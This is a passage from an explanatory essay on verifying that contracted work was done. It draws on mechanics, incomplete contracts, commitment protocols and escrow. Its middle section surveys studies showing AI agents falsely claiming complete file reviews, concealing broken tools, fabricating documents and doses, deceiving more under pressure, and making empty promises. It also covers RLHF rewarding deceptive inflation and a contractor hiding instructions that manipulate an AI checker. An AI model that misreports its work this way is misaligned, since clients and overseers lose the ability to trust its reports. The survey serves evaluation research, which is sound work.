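The owner can't see h, and honest contractors may make cheating easier. In a model by Fong and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer summarise, having some honest experts makes customers more willing to accept a recommendation, so dishonest experts can charge more for a bad one. Honesty also doesn't prevent mistakes. The mechanic who worked on the wrong hatchback would never have cheated, but the owner still drove home on the old brake pads.

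## What tests of AI agents show about completion reports

California's investigators had to prepare cars with known faults and inspect them afterwards to catch garages that billed for work they had not done. AI agents are much easier to study. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task by opening files, running commands or searching the web, and then reports to its client. The surrounding software can log every file the agent opened and every error message it received. The client usually reads only the report, but researchers can compare it with the log and repeat the same task twenty times to see how often the report contradicts the log.

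In the chain I(p) → B(p) → p, testers can observe the agent's report, I(p), and the fact, p. They can therefore measure how often the agent reports p when p is false, without having to determine the agent's belief, B(p), or whether it has beliefs at all.

### Files left unread

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review large collections of files. Their OverclaimBench test has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service (100 files) and vetting a set of mathematical proofs (240 files). Every collection was small enough for each model to read in full. The researchers gave neutral instructions and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. Each of twelve models attempted every task 20 times, except for one that refused the three tasks involving code, for a total of 1,140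 runs.

By their definition, an agent *overclaims* when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that contradicts the evidence available to it. The agent's intent and the quality of its review don't matter. An agent that opens 60 files overclaims if it reports opening 100, whether it lied or lost count, but not if it reports opening 60.

Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by that standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response was misleading because the agent either falsely claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. The researchers also planted defects in the files to see what the agents would miss.

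| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The misses came from unseen evidence rather than from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence for them, and hardly any when they had not. But a client who believes the claim has no reason to check the files again. Agents that admitted leaving files out missed even more defects, though their clients would have known that somebody still had to read those files.

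A client who believed every report would have counted 988 of the 1,140 reviews (87%) as complete. Even by the lenient test, only 32% were.

The models differed in how they misled as well as how often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 misled least often, in 59% of its incomplete reviews, and did so every time by making a false claim. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in about 10% of its incomplete reviews and failed to mention the gap in another 66%. Grok would rank as the most honest of the twelve models if only false claims counted, but it ranks fifth when omissions are included.

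In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required half the agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents and barred the other half from delegating. Delegation reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of those that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. Clients would still have been better off overall with delegation, since misleading reviews made up about 31% of runs with it and 46% without it. An agent that delegates may just be repeating what other agents told it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on such claims without checking them.

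These rates apply to demanding tasks. The researchers used large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Another language model classified the reports, but the count of files opened came directly from the logs.

### Reports on real work

The problem seems less frequent in real projects, but it is still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from recorded conversations between software developers and their agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports. Their definition is broader than overclaiming, because it also covers technical explanations and claims that go beyond what the records establish.

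They also classified 339 claims that agents conceded were inaccurate or unsupported after developers challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the developer's request was still unfulfilled. Such a report is harder to doubt because the work and the tests were real.

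Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and about 13 minutes of recorded activity. These disputes include only failures that somebody noticed, so they can't show what happens when a failure goes unnoticed.

### Obstacles and temptations

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, made it impossible for agents to do the task as asked. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which, for example, the tool for reading a file was broken or the document to download did not exist. Write g for the goal, R for the agent's final report and τ for the log. Φ is 1 if the task appears successful on the evidence given and 0 if it does not. They define "upward deception", meaning deception of a superior, as

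Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since both values are 0 or 1, this holds only when the report indicates success and the log shows failure.

When the file reader was broken, agents answered without mentioning the failure in 62.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When asked to download a document that did not exist, agents wrote one themselves and presented it as the download in 45% of cases. One agent could not find a drug's dose in its sources but reported a specific number anyway.

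How often this happens depends partly on how the client asks. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to write "I could not open the file". When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, one model's rate fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. Explicitly telling another model not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced its rate from 77.5% to 30%. Neither change eliminated the behaviour in any of the three models they tried it on.

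*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version and a version that keeps the same facts but adds pressure, a reward, a chance to escape checking, or a conflicting demand. These additions raised the rate of deception in all nine models and all three families of task, though they should have made little difference if agents misreported only through incompetence. In long tasks the average rate rose from about 31% to 87%. Grok 4.5 went from 3% to almost 100%, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Sol from 1.5% to 48%.

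The rise was smallest in coding, perhaps because running the code can expose a false claim. The Athens taxi drivers also cheated less when passengers seemed more likely to notice. Adding temptation did not always increase deception. When the researchers combined four inducements instead of using one, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, and it refused the task more often. They suggest that heavy-handed pressure makes the invitation to deceive easier to recognise.

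It is also not always clear whom the agent is deceiving. In one example, a department tells the agent to keep an assessment's original conclusion without reopening the review. An agent that then hides contrary evidence misleads the report's readers, but arguably does what the department asked.

Both studies used a language model as judge. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5, which was also one of the models they tested. Xu and colleagues used Claude Fable 5, which agreed with human judgements 97% of the time across 100 cases. This is some evidence that the judge applied the definition correctly, but not that the definition itself is right.

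### Promises that nothing will carry out

An agent can also mislead its client before there is any work to report. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, start from Singh's account of commitments and separate three kinds of failure, which a request for a reminder can illustrate:

- **Empty commitment.** A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it replies, "I'll remind you tomorrow." Nothing in its set-up can carry this out.
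- **False action claim.** The chatbot replies that it has set the reminder, and no reminder exists.
- **Unanchored promise.** The chatbot has a scheduling tool and promises the reminder, but never calls the tool.

The false action claim is a false completion report. The empty commitment won't be broken until nine o'clock tomorrow, but anyone who knows the set-up can already tell that it will be. The user leaves thinking the reminder is arranged. People ask for reminders because they expect to forget, so they may be slow to notice that none arrived.

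Tang and colleagues gave 293 such requests to four small models whose weights are public. When the models had no tools and no information about their set-up, 45.9% of replies failed, with 37.2% making empty commitments and 8.7% making false action claims. A leading commercial model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% and made no false action claims in 5,860 replies across all the set-ups.

GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own replies. In a sample checked by people, it labeled too many replies as failures. Correcting for that would lower the small models' failure rate, but not below 31.5%.

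Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failures from 45.9% to 25%, so many of the empty commitments seem to come from lacking that information. When the models had a scheduler, describing their set-up did not change the failure rate.

### Checking the booking

A log may show that an agent called the booking tool even though the client didn't get the quiet room they wanted. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a travel agent program that confirms a guest's request for a room away from the lifts and ice machines. But the program leaves the special-requests field in the booking empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

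ThinkingBox is a set of 507 office tasks of this kind. It compares the records the agent leaves in the database with those the task should have produced. The agent can take any sequence of actions that leads to the right result, but it fails if it also changes something it shouldn't have. The test therefore applies an objective criterion to the result, whereas OverclaimBench compares a report with the actions it describes.

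Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models 20 times on each task. Claude Opus 5 did best, succeeding in 66.5% of attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of the tasks. In many failed runs, the agent made valid changes to the records and ended cleanly, so neither its closing message nor its tool use reliably showed whether it had finished the task.

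In an earlier analysis of 12 models, Microsoft attributed 77.5% of failed runs to tool use and 7.9% to the quality of the final response. The 7.9% is not the rate of false reports, because Microsoft put each failed run in one main category. An agent that hit an error, failed to recover and then announced success could count as a tool failure.

### How approval can reward the appearance of success

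Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If the people comparing can't see everything the model did, they have to judge by what they believe it did, as under the belief criterion.

Suppose an evaluator values a complete file review at 10 points and a half-finished one at 5, and deducts 1 point for the extra time a complete review takes. An agent that reads half the files and admits it scores 5, and one that reads them all scores 9. An agent that reads half but claims to have read them all scores 10. A suspicious evaluator can mark down every claim of completeness, but this lowers the score for an honest claim by the same amount, so the false claim still scores a point more.

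Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, proved a general result about evaluators who see only part of what happened. Let G be the average value of an agent's work by the evaluator's own standards, and Ĝ the value that the evaluator ascribes to it on average. Let O and U be the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Then

Ĝ = G + O − U.

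Training favours the behaviour with the highest Ĝ. Compare it with the behaviour that is really best, marked with a star. By assumption Ĝ ≥ Ĝ\*. If the trained behaviour is actually worse, so that G < G\*, it follows that

O − U > O\* − U\*.

So either O is greater than O\*, or U is less than U\*. In the first case, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes its work look better than it is, and by more than the best agent would. In the second, *overjustification*, it gives up real value to correct the evaluator's low opinion, for example by documenting every step at such length that the work suffers. The proof doesn't refer to the agent's intentions, despite the word "deceptive".

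The theorem describes the behaviour that this kind of training favours at its limit, but doesn't show how far any actual model has learned it. As later evidence on that, Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. They also cite OpenAI's explanation that its o3 model made false claims about its own actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

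Automated judges can have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues describe a program trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the scores the judge gave them without making them more accurate.

OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. This may explain why, in the tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 never concealed that a document did not exist. But it concealed the lack of a download tool in 72.5% of cases. The later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. Their training in admitting failure does not seem to have carried over well to long, tedious tasks that they could have completed.

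Smyth and colleagues also offer an explanation in which training never rewards a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough, models may always have done the work they reported. A model that had learned to *report* completion would then have behaved exactly like one that had learned to complete the task, until it was given a more demanding task. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

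Developers can instead reward the result. Li and colleagues trained agents using ThinkingBox's verdicts as the reward, and report that the agents became competitive with leading models on its tasks. Rewarding results should produce more finished work, but it gives an agent that fails no particular reason to be honest about it. An agent that leaves the booking unchanged gets no reward whether it admits this or announces success, and only 30 of the 507 tasks check the final response at all.

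### What the tests leave open

The tests give strong evidence that a client's belief can be a very poor guide to fulfilment when it rests only on an agent's report. A defender of the belief criterion could still insist that the 988 reviews that looked complete *were* complete, so the tests alone don't refute it. But the researchers then couldn't state their main finding, that many of those reviews left files unread.

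Most of these tests also didn't measure what clients believed. OverclaimBench had no real clients, and many of the developers in the recorded conversations were doubtful enough to check. A report counts as "misleading" if it would mislead a trusting reader, so the rates show how often non-performance could go undetected, though careful clients would detect some of it.

Intent to deceive is harder to establish. When an agent records that it found no dose and then reports one, it is hard to attribute this to missing information. But the log doesn't show that the agent expected to deceive anyone, which is a requirement in the definition of deceit that Falcone and Firozabadi report. Xu and colleagues define deception as "goal-directed", but their judge has to infer the goal from what the agent wrote and did. The effect of temptation is the best evidence that such reports involve more than incompetence,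 though it could also come from learned habits of giving people what they seem to want. Guo and colleagues explain their results by such habits and by error messages having little influence on the agent, without assuming that it aims to deceive.

A client who wants to know whether the files have been read doesn't need to know why an agent made a false report, but the cause matters more to someone trying to prevent the next one. Telling a chatbot about its set-up can help if it doesn't know it will be switched off tomorrow, but is unlikely to help much with an agent that has learned that claiming to have read every file earns the same approval as reading them.

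## What an objective test of fulfilment requires

Software logged every file the AI agents opened, so researchers could show that the agents had left some files unread. A car owner who asked for new brake pads has only an invoice and the mechanic's word. The owner needs a test whose result depends on whether the new pads are on the car, and has to design part of it before the mechanic starts.

### What to test for, and when

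Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, imagines a power station next to a coal mine. The station needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and it is hard to specify in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal costs the mine less to produce and the station more to burn, and the mine may be within its rights to supply it. A chemist could measure the ash precisely, but that wouldn't settle whether the mine has fulfilled the contract, because the contract doesn't specify how much ash is too much.

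The parties can still agree on a limit, but by then the station depends on the mine next door, which can demand a high price for the change. Nguyen and colleagues deal with changes to a task by numbering the versions of each delegation. A revision takes effect only when both agents have agreed to it, which prevents the contractor from quietly lowering the standard or the client from quietly raising it.

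The goal condition must also specify when it has to hold. Otherwise, a garage could fit new pads for an inspection at noon and put the old ones back before the owner arrives at five. *Multiagent Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2009) treats a commitment as discharged once its goal condition holds, and uses only basic conditions that stay true once they become true, such as a book's having been delivered by 3 p.m. "The flat is warm" doesn't qualify, since a landlord could make it true for just ten minutes, but "The flat was at 20 degrees or more from seven to eleven every evening in January" does. Nobody can confirm that condition until the end of the month, and a single reading on the fifth is weak evidence for it. Testing a condition that covers a period therefore requires records from the whole period, in this case from a thermometer that logs its readings.

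### Evidence that doesn't depend on the contractor

An invoice for new brake pads only repeats the mechanic's claim to have fitted them. A photograph of a new pad is better evidence, but the mechanic chose which wheel to photograph, and the photograph may show another car. The owner needs evidence that would be different if the old pads were still there, such as a measurement of the pads on the owner's car.

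If the contractor promised a result, evidence about the steps can also make good work look bad. Chopra and Singh's *Commitment Alignment as a Basis for Interoperability in Service Engagements* describes a scripted sale in which a bookseller delivers a book and the customer then pays. A customer who pays before the book arrives breaks the script but keeps her commitment, which was to pay. But if an agent promised to read a hundred files, reading them is the task, so its log is the right kind of evidence, provided the agent can't edit it.

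Someone other than the contractor should check the work. This is harder when contractors delegate to others. Tomašev and colleagues consider a chain in which A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C. B checks C's work and signs a statement about it, and A checks both B's own work and the signed statement. A therefore relies on B's ability to check C's work, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify that ability. B is liable to A if C's work fails, which gives B a reason to be careful, but B also wants to finish and get paid.

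The checker should also be independent of the client, since a client may falsely report a failure in order to damage a competitor's reputation. If the checker is an AI, a contractor may hide instructions in the work that manipulate the checker into passing it.

Tomašev and colleagues also discuss having several agents judge the work and rewarding those who agree with the majority. This makes it harder for one careless or dishonest judge to decide the result. But if all the judges run on the same model, they may overlook the same fault and be rewarded for it.

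### Messages that cross

Honest parties can also disagree about what is owed before anybody checks any work. In Chopra and Singh's example from 2009, Bookie offers Alice a book called *Beating the Odds* for $12:

C(Bookie, Alice, Alice pays $12, Bookie delivers the book).

Alice doesn't reply, so Bookie repeats the offer. Meanwhile Alice has sent a rejection, and the two messages cross. Neither has lied or forgotten anything, but Bookie, who last saw a rejection, thinks the offer is dead, while Alice, who last saw an offer, thinks she can still have the book for $12.

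The problem is worse if a payment and a cancellation cross in transit. Alice sends Bookie $12 and concludes that Bookie now owes her the book, but Bookie has already cancelled and regards the payment as late. An investigator who knew exactly when each message left and arrived would still need a rule to decide who was right.

Chopra and Singh call two parties *aligned* if, whenever the client infers that the contractor has a commitment, the contractor infers it too. They don't require the reverse, because a seller who mistakenly thinks they owe somebody a book does no harm. Their remedy for misalignment has five rules. One commitment is stronger than another if it offers at least as much on terms that are at least as easy to meet. For example, a commitment to sell two books for $12 is stronger than a commitment to sell one for $12.

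1. An offer has no effect if the same offer, or a stronger one, has stood before.
2. A rejection or cancellation removes the commitment and all weaker ones, unless a strictly stronger one is in force.
3. Anyone who sends or receives a rejection or cancellation treats the offer as having stood before, even if the offer itself hasn't arrived yet.
4. A client who learns that the condition for a commitment has been met must tell the contractor, and a contractor who learns that the goal condition holds must tell the client.
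5. The parties settle beforehand whether payment or cancellation takes priority if they cross.

In the crossed rejection, Alice now ignores the repeated offer under the first rule, and Bookie treats the offer as no longer open under the second, so they agree. To try again on the same terms, Bookie must give the new offer a new number. In the crossed payment, Bookie must renew the commitment to deliver if payment has priority, and Alice must release Bookie if cancellation does. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to give either one priority.

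They illustrate the duty to notify with another Alice, who has promised to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear. Bob can see that it is clear, but Alice may be in a basement. Unless he tells her, she has a duty that she doesn't know about.

Agents who follow these rules are provably aligned whenever no message is still on its way and everyone has sent the notices they owe. The proof assumes that every message arrives and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent.

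In *Generalized Commitment Alignment*, Chopra and Singh (2015) criticise their own earlier remedy because its rules combine separate orders between the same two parties. If a customer has paid for two books, the seller's commitment to deliver both is stronger than the commitment to deliver either, so cancelling one order may have no effect. If the seller has priority, the customer can restore agreement only by releasing the seller from both. A customer with a million outstanding orders would have to give up all of them. The newer method numbers each transaction and lets a party cancel only a whole transaction, after which none of its commitments can revive, so no priority rule is needed. It also seems to settle the crossed payment in favour of the cancellation, so Alice would need a separate right to get her $12 back.

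Alignment means only that the parties agree about what is owed, and they can both be wrong. For example, Alice and Bookie can both believe the book has arrived when the courier has left it next door.

### What the parties can see

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015) argue in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* that the parties to a commitment can verify that it has been kept only if they can observe both the events that meet its condition and the events that fulfil it. At a shop counter, the customer and the shopkeeper can do this because both see the money and the goods change hands. If a courier delivers the goods, only the customer sees them arrive, so the shopkeeper can't tell whether the shop has kept its commitment.

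Baldoni and colleagues call an arrangement *strictly verifiable* if the parties can observe all the events that decide whether it is fulfilled. It is *weakly verifiable* if they can either observe those events or rely on a claim by someone they trust. Two arrangements that are verifiable separately may not be verifiable together. For example, a shopkeeper can check the payment and a customer can check the delivery, but joining the two transactions doesn't let the shopkeeper observe the delivery.

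Their solution is to have the courier state that the delivery took place and take responsibility for its truth. The shopkeeper then treats the claim as if it were the delivery. To allow this, they loosen the definition of a satisfied commitment, so that the client need only accept that the commitment is discharged, "independent of whether it is in fact discharged".

A courier's responsibility depends on whether the delivery was made. If the shopkeeper's acceptance of the courier's claim were enough to make a delivery real, the courier could never be liable for a false claim once the shopkeeper had accepted it. Relying on acceptance is therefore a sensible rule for updating a shop's records, but it can't be the whole account of fulfilment.

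### What they can prove to somebody else

Economists call a fact *observable* if both parties can see it and *verifiable* if they can also prove it to an outsider, such as a court. *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (Frydlinger and Hart, 2019) gives the example of a concert organiser who hires a band. Eve, the trumpeter, breaks a finger, and the band leader must replace her. Compared with Eve, Adam would cost the leader 8 more and be worth 10 less to the organiser. George would cost 6 more and be worth 14 less. Adam is the better choice overall, because the total loss is 18 with him and 20 with George, but George is cheaper for the band leader, and the contract permits either.

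Both parties know these figures, but a court may be unable to establish what a trumpeter is worth to the organiser, because the benefit may not be in money or may be hard to separate from what other suppliers contribute. It can't establish the extra cost either, since the leader never settled Eve's final terms. If a contract required "the replacement with the best balance of cost and quality", both parties could therefore judge whether the goal condition was met, but neither could prove it to a court.

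Under the usual economic assumptions, the organiser would bargain with the leader and pay them 3 to hire Adam, which covers the extra cost of 2 and splits the remaining gain. Frydlinger and Hart expect this to go less smoothly in practice, because the organiser may feel cheated and retaliate by withholding favours. They recommend that the parties adopt and discuss principles such as loyalty, so that each gives weight to the other's interests. Here, the leader would choose Adam without being paid to if they gave the organiser's losses more than half as much weight as their own.

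Economists have also devised ways to make observable facts verifiable. Hart describes one, due to Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, for a mine that receives more money if its costs are high. Suppose the mine announces a cost of $60 a ton. The power station can accept this or challenge it by naming a lower figure, say $40. If it challenges, the mine pays a large fine to a third party and must then decide whether to supply coal at $50, halfway between the two figures. A mine whose true cost is $40 will agree to supply, because it makes $10 a ton. This exposes the lie, and the station receives the fine. A mine whose true cost is $60 will refuse, and the station must pay a fine for the false challenge. Because the mine expects this, it reports its true cost from the start.

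Hart knows of no contract that uses such a scheme, and concludes that people are not as rational as it requires. The scheme would also do little for a deceived client. The station can challenge a false figure only because it knows the true one, but a car owner who believes what the mechanic says has no reason to challenge it. The condition of the brake pads isn't observable in the economists' sense until somebody takes the wheel off.

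An inspection can show the owner whether the brake work was done. If the inspector records the date, the registration number and the thickness of the pads, a court can verify it too. Without that record, the owner may know the work was not done and still lose the case. *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* (Scott) points out that enforcement is expensive and that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did.

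### What a pass is worth

Suppose mechanics finish 80% of brake jobs, and an independent inspector passes 95% of the finished jobs and 10% of the unfinished ones. Out of 100 jobs, the results are as follows.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Finished** | 76 | 4 |
| **Unfinished** | 2 | 18 |

There are 78 passes, and 76 of them are correct, so

P(finished | pass) = 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97.

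The mechanic's report alone raised the probability that the job was finished only to 83%. The inspector is 9.5 times as likely to pass a finished job as an unfinished one, so a pass raises the odds that the job is finished from 4:1 to 38:1, or about 97%.

A failed inspection is less conclusive. Of the 22 jobs that fail, 4 (about 18%) were done properly, so the owner should take a second look before accusing anyone.

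The chance that a passed job was finished also depends on how often the garage finishes its jobs. If it finishes only 30% of them, the same inspector would pass 28.5 finished jobs and 7 unfinished ones out of 100, so a pass would mean about an 80% chance that the work was done. An owner who knows the inspector's error rates but not the garage's completion rate can't calculate this chance, though a pass still makes it more likely that the work was done.

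If a second inspector has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently, approval from both raises the odds to 361:1. If both only read the part number on the invoice, they will approve the same unfinished jobs, so the second inspection adds nothing.

### Why clients check only some reports

If every inspection costs $50, few owners will want to inspect every job. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyses agreements in which only one party knows the outcome unless somebody pays to verify it. The theory explains why so many loans require a fixed repayment instead of one that varies with the borrower's fortunes.

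Suppose a lender is due $120 from a business whose earnings it can't see. If the borrower pays the full $120, the lender doesn't need to know whether the business earned $130 or $500. If the borrower claims to have earned only $70, the lender pays for an audit and takes whatever the business has. The lender has to verify claims that reduce the payment, since otherwise every borrower would make them, but it doesn't have to verify the others.

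Duncan and Nolan show that the best contract in this kind of model also depends on how accurate the audit is. In their model, an inaccurate audit can lead to a wrongful penalty. Standard debt contracts are then often best, while an accurate audit favours contracts that give the investor a share of the business.

A mechanic gets paid for reporting that a brake job is done, so the owner needs to verify that report. The owner can usually believe a mechanic who admits the job failed. Most reports are claims of success, though, so skipping the admissions of failure alone avoids few inspections, and checking a random sample avoids more.

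Return to the mechanic who saves $190 by faking the job and stands to lose $800 in pay and fines if an inspector fails it. If owners have a share s of jobs inspected, a fake fails with probability 0.9s and an honest job with probability 0.05s. Faking therefore pays only if

190 > (0.9s − 0.05s) × 800,

or when s is below about 28%. Inspecting three jobs in ten is enough to deter a mechanic who cares only about money, and costs an average of $15 a job instead of $50. An honest mechanic would still have a 1.5% chance of a wrongful penalty, which costs $12 on average out of a profit of $100. A second look after each failure would reduce this.

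The owners also have to keep inspecting even after all the mechanics have become honest, when each inspection looks like a waste of $50. Townsend assumes that people submit to verification and honour claims as they agreed beforehand. Owners would need something similar, such as a motoring club that collects a fee from everyone and sends out the inspectors.

### Work done to pass the test

The inspector's 10% error rate was measured on jobs by mechanics who weren't preparing for the inspection. Suppose they learn that the inspector removes only the left front wheel, and start fitting new pads on the left side alone. If the inspector now passes 60% of unfinished jobs, a pass means about an 86% chance that the work is done, which is hardly better than the mechanic's word. To guard against this, the inspector can choose the wheel at random and measure the error rates again from time to time.

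The contractor may also satisfy the contract and neglect whatever it leaves out. In a discussion of outsourcing, Oxford Law Blogs (2023) lists corner-cutting on quality among the problems with incomplete contracts. Hart's example is the private prison. American governments write elaborate contracts covering food, hygiene, health care, education and recreation, but Hart thinks they leave significant gaps over the guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A company can then save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards who may not know how to handle a violent prisoner. Hart cites evidence that private prisons are more violent.

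If the company running such a prison has done everything the contract specifies, a better inspection would not reveal a breach. The government needs a better contract or has to run the prison itself, as Hart and colleagues recommend for maximum-security prisons. But in the case of the left front wheel, the contract is fine and the inspection is at fault.

Tomašev and colleagues warn of contractors who complete the task but also plant a hidden flaw to exploit later. Such work would pass a test that checks only the requested result, so the goal condition has to include what the contractor must not do. They also point out that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks, which makes that record weak evidence of how it would handle a hard one.

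### Certificates, escrow and automatic payment

Clients already use several devices to link payment to evidence of completion, and each can pay for unfinished work in its own way.

| Device | What releases the money | How unfinished work can still earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | The work passes an agreed trial | The trial doesn't reveal the fault |
| Architect's certificate | A professional approves the work | The architect overlooks the fault |
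| Escrow | The client or a third party approves | Whoever approves is mistaken |
| Automated contract | A data source reports the event | The data are wrong |

In an acceptance test, a heating engineer might run a new boiler for 24 hours while the householder watches the thermometer. Both parties agree on the trial beforehand, and both can see and record the result. The test works well for faults that appear within a day, but it can't show that the boiler will last ten winters, which is why boilers also come with a warranty.

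An architect can notice things the householder would not, and can inspect the work before plaster covers it. But the owner usually chooses and pays the architect, so the builder may doubt the architect's independence. Kent's architect, who had missed the wrong brands of pipe, later refused to certify the final payment, and the court awarded the builder the money anyway. The parties can agree to make payment depend on a certificate, but the architect can still misjudge the work.

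With escrow, a third party holds the client's money until the job is done. This protects the contractor from a client who disappears and the client from a contractor who takes the money and does nothing. But escrow doesn't include a check that the job was done, so if payment depends only on the client's approval, a client who believes a false report will release the money.

An automated contract, often called a smart contract, is a program that makes the payment itself when its condition is met. Neither party can back out, which is an advantage if they distrust each other. But the program can't check a delivery itself, so it has to rely on outside data, such as a courier's scan. If the driver scans a parcel at the wrong house, the program will still pay. Tomašev and colleagues also propose cryptographic proofs, which let a contractor show that a certain program ran correctly on certain data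 without revealing the data. This may be all the client needs for a calculation. For a brake job, such a proof could show that the software correctly processed the number typed into it, but not that anyone measured a brake pad.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* combines several of these devices. A client should delegate a task only if somebody can check the outcome precisely, and should otherwise split it until each part can be checked. This works well for reviewing a hundred files, since each file's review can be checked separately, but less well for translating a novel. Twenty translators could each produce an accurate chapter and still give the heroine twenty different ways of speaking, so somebody has to read the whole book.

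For tasks that are hard to check, the contractor posts a bond before starting. The work then counts as good unless the client challenges it within a fixed period and posts a matching bond. If the parties can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

This is cheap when most work is good, but it works only if the client has a reason to challenge. Suppose the job costs $300 and each bond is $100. A client who wins gets the $300 back, and one who loses forfeits the $100 bond. If the panel is always right, challenging is worthwhile only if the client thinks the work has more than a 25% chance of being unfinished. After the mechanic's report alone, the chance is about 17%, so the owner should let the deadline pass. After a failed inspection, it is about 82%, so the owner should challenge. The panel can therefore correct a failure only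 if something else, such as an inspection, detects it first.

The parties also have to decide what happens if a failure is discovered after the deadline. Tomašev and colleagues would then lower the contractor's reputation score, although the money has already been released. The protocol of Nguyen and colleagues doesn't let a discharged commitment return to execution, so a client who later discovered that the evidence was forged would need a new agreement or a remedy outside the protocol. A short deadline lets honest contractors use their earnings sooner, but it may pass before a fault appears, which can take months in brakes and boilers.

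### Whether a test only moves the problem

One objection is that tests never measure the goal itself. The inspector measures the thickness of a brake pad, but the owner wanted new pads of the right type, properly fitted, so that the car would stop. A thick pad can be the wrong type, and good pads don't help much if the brake fluid is leaking.

This is true, and it is a reason not to define fulfilment as passing the test. A test can only stand in for a standard that is separate from it. The parties can decide to make the measurement itself the goal condition, which may be wise if they can't check anything else. The contractor then has to achieve that measurement, and the client bears the risk that it won't serve the purpose. Otherwise a pass is evidence that the contractor achieved what was promised, and its strength depends on how often the thing measured is achieved without the thing promised,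 or the reverse.

Using an inspector differs from relying on the belief criterion, even though the owner has to believe the inspector just as they had to believe the mechanic. The owner's belief now depends on the condition of the pads in a way it didn't before. When the work is unfinished, the mechanic says "done" 80% of the time, while the inspector says "pass" 10% of the time. In that 10% of cases, the owner will believe that the job is done when it isn't.

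The owner can also test the inspector, as California's investigators tested garages, by sending in cars whose condition is already known. Suppose the inspector is given 20 cars with old pads and passes 2 of them. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but with so few cars, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. At 32%, a pass would mean a 92% chance that the work was done, compared with 97% at an error rate of 10%. Setting up the trial requires somebody to take the wheels off and look carefully, which is too expensive for every job but affordable for twenty cars. That person could be mistaken too, and at some point the owner will reasonably stop checking without having proved that a mistake is impossible.

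### Goals that only the client can feel

A customer with a bad back orders a chair, and the maker promises that the customer will be able to sit in it for a full working day without pain. Only the customer can feel whether the chair causes pain, so it may seem that this commitment, at least, is fulfilled when the customer believes it is.

People usually know whether their back hurts, so the belief and the fact will nearly always agree, but they are still different things. After ten minutes in the showroom, a persuasive salesperson may convince the customer that the chair will be comfortable all day, when in fact it is uncomfortable by three in the afternoon. The customer sincerely believed that the chair met the condition, and was wrong. Memory can also be wrong. A customer who was uncomfortable all Tuesday may read some glowing reviews and, a month later, remember that Tuesday as a good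 day.

The goal condition is that the customer sits in the chair for a working day without pain. The salesperson can convince the customer of this when it is false, so the customer's belief isn't enough to fulfil the promise, even though the condition concerns the customer's own experience.

The hardest case is one in which the deception itself relieves the pain. Suppose the maker falsely claims that a famous surgeon designed the chair, and the customer is so reassured that they relax and sit all day without pain. If a day without pain was all the maker promised, the maker has fulfilled the promise, though the customer may have a separate complaint about the lie. The comfort fulfilled the promise, even though a false belief helped to cause it. If the customer had believed the lie and still been in pain, the maker would have broken the promise.

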